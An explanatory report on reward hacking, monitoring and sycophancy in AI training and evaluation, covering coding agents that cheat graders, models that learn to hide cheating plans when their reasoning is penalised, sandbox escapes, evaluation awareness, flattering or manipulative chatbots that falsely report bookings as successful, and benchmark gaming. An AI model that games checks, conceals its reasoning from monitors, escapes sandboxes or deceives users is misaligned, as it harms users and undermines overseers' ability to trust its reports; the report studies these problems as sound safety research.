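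| Share of tasks | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a flagged shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with a flagged shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The same monitor also counted the hacks, so any hack it missed would count as a clean pass, and the true rate of hacking may be higher than 0.6 percent. The drop in total passes is better evidence that the model used fewer shortcuts, because the tests alone determine the number of passes.

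For other work, the grader has to judge quality too, which gives a model more to exploit. When the Qwen team used an AI judge that looked at the code and screenshots of web pages, models learned to raise their scores by writing increasingly long code. A judge that clicked through the running page avoided this problem, because extra code doesn't by itself make a page work better.

AI judges also make mistakes nobody trained them to make. The team asked one to assess whole software projects, and it often read the code without running it. It sometimes repaired a bug before grading the project, or made excuses for a failed test. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four projects in 67 percent of cases, up from 58 percent. A further version with longer lists of rules lowered the figure to 60 percent, apparently because the judge couldn't follow them all.

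### Rewarding a model for reporting a broken task

Rewarding a model for reporting a broken task would give it the safe exit that OpenAI's agents lacked in the Hugging Face incident.

The reward for reporting a broken task is hard to set. Suppose that solving a task earns 1 point, and that cheating on a broken task earns 1 point only if it goes undetected, which happens half the time. A report must then earn more than 0.5 to be worth more than cheating. But if any report earns 0.6, a model with a 40 percent chance of solving a sound task does better by calling it broken. The grader could reward only correct reports, but then someone has to know which tasks are broken. Developers could break some on purpose, as Zhong and colleagues did for ImpossibleBench, though a model might learn to recognise those. Better detection of cheating also helps. If only one cheat in ten went undetected, a report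 would need to earn just over 0.1, and few models would report a task as broken when they had a fair chance of solving it.

Most of the evidence for this remedy is indirect. In ImpossibleBench, GPT-5, with no further training, cheated far less when it could hand a task to a human. Anthropic has tested a similar idea with Siren, which gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weak *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Something outside the sandbox would help with the task. O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026), in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, report that models reached outside up to 96 percent less often with simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules or providing a tool for reporting its flaws.

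Both results concern how developers set up a task, not what they reward. The Qwen team used the reactions of software engineers to its coding assistant, including rejections such as "no, revert it", to train a model. On tasks that the model failed to solve, an AI judge scored its communication 26.5 percent higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. This is only weak evidence that rewards can teach a model to report problems honestly, because the score came from an AI judge and covers more than admitting failure.

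### Telling the model that the hack is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the loophole open, but during training the developer adds a sentence to the prompt that permits or even requests the hack. A model that hacks is then following instructions, so rewarding it should not reinforce disobedience, which could lead to much wider misbehaviour. The developer removes the sentence after training.

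An example prompt in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) lists some known hacks, says that one purpose of the training is to find weak environments, and asks the model to hack whenever it can. It adds, "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case." The study also found that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not give the same protection.

Models can behave very differently in training and in use. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models exploited a loophole nearly 100 percent of the time when an added sentence pointed them towards it, and almost never after the researchers removed that sentence. In Anthropic's more realistic experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation substantially reduced wider misalignment, and the company has used the method to train its production models.

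But an inoculated model can still misbehave when its prompt contains a trigger. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as "Wagner" for a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model said its name was Hitler in 31 percent of its answers to a question in the format of those 90 examples. They then inoculated the model by repeating the training with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". This brought the rate close to zero in most training runs but failed in one out of ten. When they included the instruction in the test, the rate rose to nearly 100 percent, far above that of the model without inoculation.

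Other sentences worked as triggers, including the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained a model on insecure code with a prompt that called it malicious and evil. The trained model later gave misaligned answers when a prompt told it to be "maximally truth-seeking". The same prompt had no such effect on the original model.

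Real reinforcement learning may leave weaker triggers, because the model learns from its own answers rather than another source's. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers it had written itself. The exact inoculation prompt still produced misaligned answers about 12 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent after training on another model's answers. Similar or opposite prompts no longer produced them. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The triggers varied widely between models and even between repeated training runs, so these rates are a poor guide to what a particular developer should expect.

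Later work suggests that whether a prompt acts as a trigger depends on more than its wording. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers put the model into an internal state similar to the one produced by the inoculation prompt. This similarity predicted a trigger's strength better than textual similarity did. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a related method that marks the unwanted behaviour with an invented word. Every tested cue that contained the word increased misalignment, and prompts that negated the word often did too.

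Inoculation therefore seems useful for limiting the damage from loopholes that a developer hasn't found, but a model that passes standard tests may still have some of that damage. The risk is especially high for a coding assistant because its users' prompts may look much like its training tasks.

### Why punishing bad reasoning can misfire

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and some state a plan to cheat. Penalising these statements may not stop the cheating, because a model can also avoid the penalty by leaving the plan out. If cheating still earns a reward, the model scores higher by hiding its plan than by not cheating. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a model penalised for stating such plans learned to hide them and kept cheating.

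Google came across the same problem by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty meant for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's safety report. Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent during the run, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26 percent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

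If the signs in the solutions count hacks accurately, 1,000 hacks at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from 112 to about 459. A developer who judged the run by that reasoning would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

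Penalising a model's output can also cause problems. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026), researchers penalised solutions that a monitor flagged as hacks. Depending on the monitor's errors, the penalty either favoured models that wrote deceptive justifications or punished valid solutions. Repairing the faulty task during training, without any penalty, avoided both problems. The experiment covered 20 training runs of a small, 4-billion-parameter model.

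One possible reason the Qwen team's monitor succeeded despite this is that it checks what the agent did, such as which web pages it opened, and a model can't explain that away. The model could still learn to use channels the monitor doesn't cover, which is why the team kept updating the list of shortcuts. Developers who don't penalize the model's reasoning also keep a way to discover such channels.

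### Fewer escapes and more suspicion

Recent test results suggest that developers are making progress. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 less likely to escape in controlled tests. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 percent for its successor, Mythos 5.2, and 3.3 percent for Opus 5.5.

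However, O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that recent Claude models still reach outside in a fifth to a third of Siren's cases, and that the main improvement is in how the models behave afterwards. The figures don't separate the effects of different training changes, so the improvement can't be credited to any one of these remedies.

Another difficulty is that Mythos 5.2 more often suspects that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) cites Anthropic's own audits, in which a judge examined records of the model's internal activity. Awareness of being tested appeared to influence a choice in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36 percent for Opus 5.5 and 35 percent for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour.

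An increase of eight points since Mythos 5.1 seems too small to explain a drop from 39 to 3.1 percent. But the two sets of figures come from different tests, and a sandbox with an obvious hole may arouse more suspicion than most. It would be more informative to compare how often the model misbehaves when it believes the situation is real and when it doesn't. In peralice's small study of Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model, merely mentioning a benchmark sharply reduced cheating.

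### The cost of checking

*The Verification Horizon* argues that checking an AI agent's work has become harder than producing it. People usually expect the opposite, as with a crossword, which is easier to check than to complete. A good grader must be cheap enough to use throughout training, faithful to what the user wants, and robust against models that try to exploit it. According to the Qwen team, most existing graders have only two of these qualities. Unit tests are cheap and fairly robust but cover little of what users want. AI judges are cheap and more faithful, but a stronger model can learn to fool them. Human experts are faithful and robust but far too expensive to grade millions of attempts.

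The team concludes that no fixed grader will keep working as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding their graders. The theoretical part of its argument is weaker than it looks. The team cites Skalse and colleagues to support its claim that reward hacking is inevitable, but their theorem shows only that a reward is exploitable in principle. It also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide whether every possible program does what it should, but a grader only has to judge the programs that a model writes. The team's experience is more persuasive, since agents found new ways to cheat after it cleaned the git history, and its monitor needed regular updates.

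*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the scale of the company's search for break-ins by its own models. A first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts overlooked a set that turned out to contain a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. This found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The result was valuable reassurance, but it did not improve the product.

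Developers also save compute by forgoing graders they know would be useful. The Qwen team decided against a judge that would explore each web page freely, partly because of the compute it would need. The team instead used one that plans all its clicks in advance, which needs less compute but can't investigate anything unexpected.

A developer in a hurry has further reasons to spend too little on checking. Checks cost money and delay a release immediately, while the harm from an undetected hack may come months later and fall on someone else, as it did on Hugging Face. Skipping the checks can even make a model look better. In the Qwen team's comparison, the model trained without a monitor passed 69 percent of the tasks and the model trained with one passed 61 percent, so a company that looked only at the pass rate would have chosen the model that cheated more. The monitored model was probably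 better at programming, since it solved about 50 percent more tasks without a flagged shortcut, but a developer would have to pay for the monitor to find this out.

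## What goes wrong when user approval is the reward?

Users are the cheapest graders for a company because they rate chatbot answers for free, including advice that no automatic test could mark, such as how to handle a quarrel or whether a business plan makes sense. But people like to hear that they are right. A model rewarded for their approval may learn to say what pleases them instead of what is true or useful, a tendency called *sycophancy*.

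### How approval becomes a training signal

User approval can affect both how a chatbot is trained and which version is released. During training, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can serve as a reward, and their choices between two answers can train a reward model, just as paid raters' choices do. Before a release, OpenAI tries new versions on small groups of users in *A/B tests*, comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The results help OpenAI decide which version everyone gets.

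An A/B test of this kind is a poor check on the training because it measures much the same thing that the training rewards. If training has taught a model to flatter, the users in the test will probably enjoy the flattery, and the company will count it as an improvement.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) explain in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* why developers want to train on users' ratings: the data cost nothing, satisfied users use the product more, and the model can adapt to each person's tastes. But some users give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and many can't see everything the chatbot did. Users also give ratings long before most consequences appear. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can give a thumbs-up within seconds, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

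### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. It combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One of the changes was a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

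Engineers made many versions of the update and picked the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that one of these, known internally as HH, stood out in A/B tests because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. HH also did well on OpenAI's other evaluations, but none of those the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Anthropic, a rival, had built a test for sycophancy in 2022, and OpenAI had instructed its models to avoid sycophancy in its own published guidelines.

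Before a release, experienced staff also talk to the model and judge how it feels, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Accounts differ on what they noticed. According to OpenAI, some testers said the model felt slightly off and some worried more about its tone and style, but no one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. On either account, experts had warned the company, but it released the model because the numbers were favourable, a decision it later called wrong.

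The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. People soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI acknowledged that the model also had more serious faults, including validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging people to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

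That earlier version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as more balanced, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. Reverting to a version before GG would have lost its gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI put qualities it could measure well ahead of one it could not yet measure, much as the agent does in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of work with several tasks.

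In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the week of the withdrawal, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This would help with the advice about quitting a job, but someone dependent on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for a long time. More usefully, OpenAI promised in a fuller account on 2 May to treat behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B tests looked good, and to add sycophancy tests to its review.

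GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, was less validating and pushed back against delusional ideas. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite a comparison in which psychiatrists at Stanford University and the non-profit Common Sense Media found that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but could miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

### Allegations and evidence of harm

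By November 2025, OpenAI faced five lawsuits over deaths, including one filed by the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis line to him but also discouraged him from telling his family about his intentions. The chatbot's messages are on record, but the claim that they caused his death is an allegation. His conversations about suicide began in March, so the HH update cannot have started them. After his parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations.

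The same investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are good evidence that such crises happen, but they don't show how many would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI's analysis of conversations after the release of GPT-5 found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 percent of users, or about 560,000 people, but some of them may also have been ill before they used ChatGPT.

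Chatbots can still make an existing illness worse. *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an analysis in which chatbots frequently reinforced users' delusional and even dangerous beliefs. Because the study selected people with delusions, it is evidence of how chatbots respond to them, but little evidence of how often chatbots cause delusions.

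Studies of ordinary users have a similar problem, because heavy chatbot use may make people lonely or lonely people may use chatbots more. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month and found the worst mental and social outcomes among those who used ChatGPT most. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues, in which heavier voluntary use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence, but the conditions the researchers assigned had no significant effect.

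### Models that learn to manipulate

Researchers had linked sycophancy to human feedback well before the GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that models tend to confirm users' beliefs, change correct answers under pressure, and judge work more favourably if the user claims to have written it. They also found that the people who compare answers for training can favour one that agrees with the user, even when it is no more truthful. Williams and colleagues caution that it is unclear how much sycophancy comes from this training and how much from earlier training on text.

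Williams and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by another language model. Within a few rounds of training, Llama encouraged users to take drugs or commit violence if they said they wanted to. In another setting, it had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error. Users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see the tool, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

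The researchers then made only some of the users in the therapy conversations willing to reward harmful advice. Even when just 2 percent of users were willing, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and gave harmful advice only to them. At that rate, a tester who read 100 random conversations would see about two such users. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

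Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but barely reduced the harmful advice, even when these examples made up three quarters of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model instead began to talk users out of travelling, for example by asking if they really wanted to go to New York in this weather.

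All the users in these experiments were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that most real people would not rate answers as these users did. They also described the vulnerable users in ways that implied gullibility, although the results held without this hint. The finding about the 2 percent matters most for a real product, because it shows that the problem can arise when only a few people reward bad advice. A company could therefore improve its average results and still harm the users least able to judge the advice.

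### Moloch's Bargain

Businesses that use AI can also train models to please an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the winners. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers instructed the models to remain truthful.

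These are the results for text feedback, where a win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement over the original model:

| Task | Model | Win rate against original | Type of falsehood | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresented product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresented product | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
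| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou call this "competitive success achieved at the cost of alignment". The 188.6 percent increase in social media disinformation in their abstract is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent of posts. The abstract also pairs some figures from different experiments. For example, the 6.3 percent gain in sales comes from Llama trained only on winning pitches, but the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing reported with it comes from Llama trained with text feedback.

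The falsehoods don't explain most of the success. Llama won about 59 more sales contests per 1,000 than an even split, but it misrepresented the product in only about three more pitches per 1,000. Even if each of those three had turned a loss into a win, the other 56 wins would need another explanation, such as livelier writing. On social media, Llama became more popular while spreading less disinformation. Competition for an audience can make a model less honest as a side effect, but these models could have made most of their gains without the added falsehoods.

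Misrepresentation in sales and populist language in elections still rose with a second simulated audience, described by age, income and similar traits instead of life stories. With this audience, election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. In a separate test, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions 56 percent of the time, so the gain in persuasiveness was not produced by the simulation alone. But these people never received the products, whereas real customers could complain or return them.

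### What sycophantic answers do to people

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. Experiments with human participants have mostly compared a flattering chatbot with a more candid one. In an experiment described in the 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The sycophantic version endorsed users about as often as commercial models do. People who used it rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than those who used the more candid version, and their willingness to repair the relationship was about half a point lower.

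Participants also rated the sycophantic answers 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that relied on those ratings would have released the version that left people less willing to apologise. The Decoder reports that the effect was no smaller when the chatbot used a neutral, machine-like tone or when participants were told the answer came from an AI.

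In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and looked for effects over three weeks. By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They did not spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble. The study used topics where validation could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, so the effect may be even smaller in everyday use.

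Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, asked whether people decide better with a sycophantic adviser or with no AI at all. Their 1,500 participants faced tasks such as investing money, forecasting share prices or dividing a sum with a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63 percent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet chatbot users who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than such people did without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82 percent had expected them to end up further apart.

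This is probably because even a biased adviser provides facts and some counterarguments, and people who expect flattery can discount it. The chatbot made participants more accurate on questions with a correct answer. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but still didn't drive them apart.

These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues, because an adviser who favors your side can be better than no adviser and worse than a candid one. The subject probably matters too, since a person choosing investments wants to choose well, while a person describing a quarrel may mainly want support.

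### Subscriptions, advertising and time

How much a company gains from flattery depends on how it earns money. If a subscription costs $20 a month, a subscriber who sends 1,000 messages pays the same as one who sends ten, and costs more to serve. The company therefore gains from flattery only if it keeps people subscribed. With advertising, each extra conversation is another chance to show an advert, so the company gains directly from the time users spend. The advertiser also becomes another principal, one who wants the user to buy something, and El and Zou's sales experiment suggests what training a model to sell could do.

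Williams and colleagues expect language models to face the same commercial pressure as the recommender systems that choose what people see online. The prediction is reasonable given the incentives, but we can't tell from it how much more sycophantic a chatbot with adverts would be.

There is better evidence that competition for users affected OpenAI's decisions. After OpenAI released GPT-5, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" in the October 2025 message that accompanied the 5 percent growth goal, and wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. That month Altman announced that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems. Customers can now choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly".

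Letting people choose their chatbot may not reduce sycophancy. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

OpenAI has also acted against some users' wishes. It announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, despite protests that its successor was colder. Fortune (2026) reports that only 0.1 percent of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day, so by then the company had little to lose.

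### Do users leave a chatbot that flatters them?

If users abandon products they can't trust, competition should punish sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) cites an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. The public reaction to HH, a version that had done well in OpenAI's tests, also supports this view, since complaints forced the company to withdraw it within days. But the loudest critics may not have been typical users, and the withdrawal came too soon to tell how many people would have left.

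Conlon and Schwardmann's paper, dated October 2026, provides more direct evidence. Participants in their experiment found the extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. The researchers also sent opening messages from the experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the experiment's ordinary chatbot, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones. This is the broadest recent measurement, but it covers only first replies, and the worst reported cases developed over long conversations.

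The ordinary level of sycophancy is still high. Naveed and Fain tested GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with its default behaviour and with instructions that made it more objective or more sycophantic. By default, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7 percent of the time on a survey of opinions about language research. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer to a factual question, the default version's accuracy was 59.6 percent, compared with 81.9 percent for the objective version and 8.7 percent for the most sycophantic one.

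Naveed and Fain then had about 400 people use these versions to discuss policy or improve an email. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the default. They rated the extra-sycophantic versions no better than the default. These tasks gave people little chance to catch factual errors by the chatbot, so the ratings don't show that users would forgive such errors. But the ratings fit Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that existing models already flatter people about as much as they like. Competition may then stop developers from adding more flattery, but a developer that removes some would get lower ratings.

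## How do developers game the measures that others judge them by?

A developer that makes its chatbot less flattering may fall in public rankings, because one of the best-known rankings is based on users' votes. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) writes in *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed* that a high position is worth real money, especially from investors. Few buyers or journalists can test models thoroughly themselves, so a company that raises its scores without improving its product may not get caught.

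A developer can inflate a model's test scores in at least four ways. Test questions and their answers may get into the training data, which researchers call *contamination*, so the model recalls answers it should have to work out. The developer can also tune a model to the style of a known test, run many tests and publish only the flattering results, or submit a special version of the model that customers never get. Contamination is often accidental, since developers train on much of the public internet, but submitting a special version is always deliberate.

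### Private versions on Chatbot Arena

On the website Chatbot Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site's operator, LMArena, turns these votes into scores with the same kind of logistic formula that developers use to train reward models. A model with a 17-point lead over another should win about 52 percent of their contests, and one with a 100-point lead should win about 64 percent.

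Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) audited this ranking in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using data on 2 million contests, 243 models and 42 providers from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested several unreleased versions of a model at once, under assumed names, and could then publish the score of just one. They counted 10 private versions from Google and 27 from Meta in early 2025, when Meta was about to release its Llama 4 models. They found none from academic laboratories.

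Choosing the best of several scores rewards luck as well as quality. If Meta's 27 versions had all been equally good, their scores would have differed only by chance. The standard error is the typical size of such a chance difference. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution averages 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the best score would be about two standard errors too high. One model that Singh and colleagues submitted had a 95 percent confidence interval of about 21 points either way, which implies a standard error of nearly 11 points. The best of 27 such scores would be a little over 20 points too high.

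As a test, they had submitted that model twice under different names. The identical copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other developers' models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* points out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so the difference between them is ordinary noise. A company can still exploit that noise if it can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one. LMArena has a stronger objection to a simulation in the audit, in which testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. The size of that gain depends on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers chose, and elsewhere the audit gives a gain of only about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena estimates a gain of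 about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and adds that this advantage fades after the release as new users vote on the published model.

LMArena also argues that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best one. Both sides can be right about part of the gain. If the true scores of 27 versions had a standard deviation of 20 points, and the measurement errors had a standard deviation of 10, the top version would score about 45 points above the average version, with about 36 of those points from a real difference and 9 from luck. But a real difference on Chatbot Arena reflects what its voters like, and a company that tests only one version can't look for the version they like most. A second simulation in the audit shows how a weaker family of models can overtake a stronger one in this way.

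LMArena and the auditors disagree about whether all providers had the same chance to test unreleased models. LMArena says that its policy on these models has been public since March 2024 and that any provider may submit as many versions as the site has capacity for. Several of the auditors work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this connection. LMArena says it helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, including those that handle images. The auditors say that Cohere had tested no private versions before their experiment, and that they learned of the practice only by asking why their own model appeared in so few contests. If so, the policy favoured companies that already knew how to use it, even though it was open to everyone.

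Frequent testing also gives a company more of the users' prompts, which it can train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, compared with 29.7 percent for 83 open-weight models together. To test how much such data helps, they varied its share of a model's training mixture. As the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, while its performance on other tasks improved little. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so one cannot draw certain conclusions from the result about scores on the live site. The objection is fair about the size of the effect, but a large gain on one test with little gain elsewhere is what one would expect from tuning to a test.

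In response to the audit, the operators promised to mark retired models clearly. They also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would label its score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in. The new votes correct for luck but not for tuning. Singh and colleagues had asked for more, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private versions, such as three at a time.

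### The Llama 4 dispute

Meta's use of the LMArena leaderboard became a public controversy when the company released Llama 4 in April 2025. The launch announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, credited "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model with a score of 1417, but the version that people could download was different. After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests. The Decoder reports that Llama 4's answers in them were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons, which suggests that Meta had tuned it for the voters. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that the unmodified Maverick later ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

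Meta also faced rumours that it had trained Llama 4 on test sets, the questions used to evaluate finished models. ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores* reports that Ahmad Al-Dahle, the company's head of generative AI, called this "simply not true". The Chatbot Arena contests can't show whether it did, because the site has no fixed set of questions to train on.

Meta did not deny submitting a special version. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, Meta said the version was optimised for chat and that it was experimenting with many variants. The article adds that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised models and that Meta had correctly labelled its entry as experimental. LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to human voters. Because the label was accurate,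 this looks like gaming rather than fraud, but readers of the announcement could easily have thought that the publicly available model had scored 1417.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

Many benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, which makes them much easier to contaminate than Chatbot Arena, whose users supply new questions every day. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, cite an early case in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. This suggests that it had memorised the older solutions.

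SWE-bench Verified had the same weakness. OpenAI released this set of 500 real software problems in August 2024, after engineers reviewed 1,699 candidates to remove faulty ones. Developers soon made its scores a standard part of new model announcements. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped reporting them.

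One reason was faulty tests. OpenAI's staff picked 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4 percent). In one case the tests called a function by a name that the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution failed unless the model happened to use the same name. Other tests checked for repairs that the description didn't ask for.

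The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each task. All three could reproduce the original human repair or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and repair, including the line numbers, from little more than the task's ID.

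Because of these two faults together, a higher score near the top of the scale may mainly mean that a model remembers more. If honest work can hardly ever pass 82 of the 500 problems, a model that has never seen them should score no higher than about 84 percent. The best published score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so the field was approaching that limit. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that its staff considered almost impossible. Those tasks are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-month gain. In its reasoning on one of them, the model used its memory of a later version of the software to guess a parameter that the tests required.

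None of this shows that any company cheated. The benchmark's problems came from public code that many developers train on, and models from three rival companies had seen some of them. But companies had little reason to search hard for contamination that raised their own scores. Reiter had been suspicious of OpenAI's role for other reasons in 2025, when a researcher ran the benchmark on OpenAI's o1 and got a much lower score than the company had reported. Reiter suspected that OpenAI had chosen changes to the benchmark that suited its models, but offers no direct evidence for this, and OpenAI's later criticism of its own benchmark is some evidence against it.

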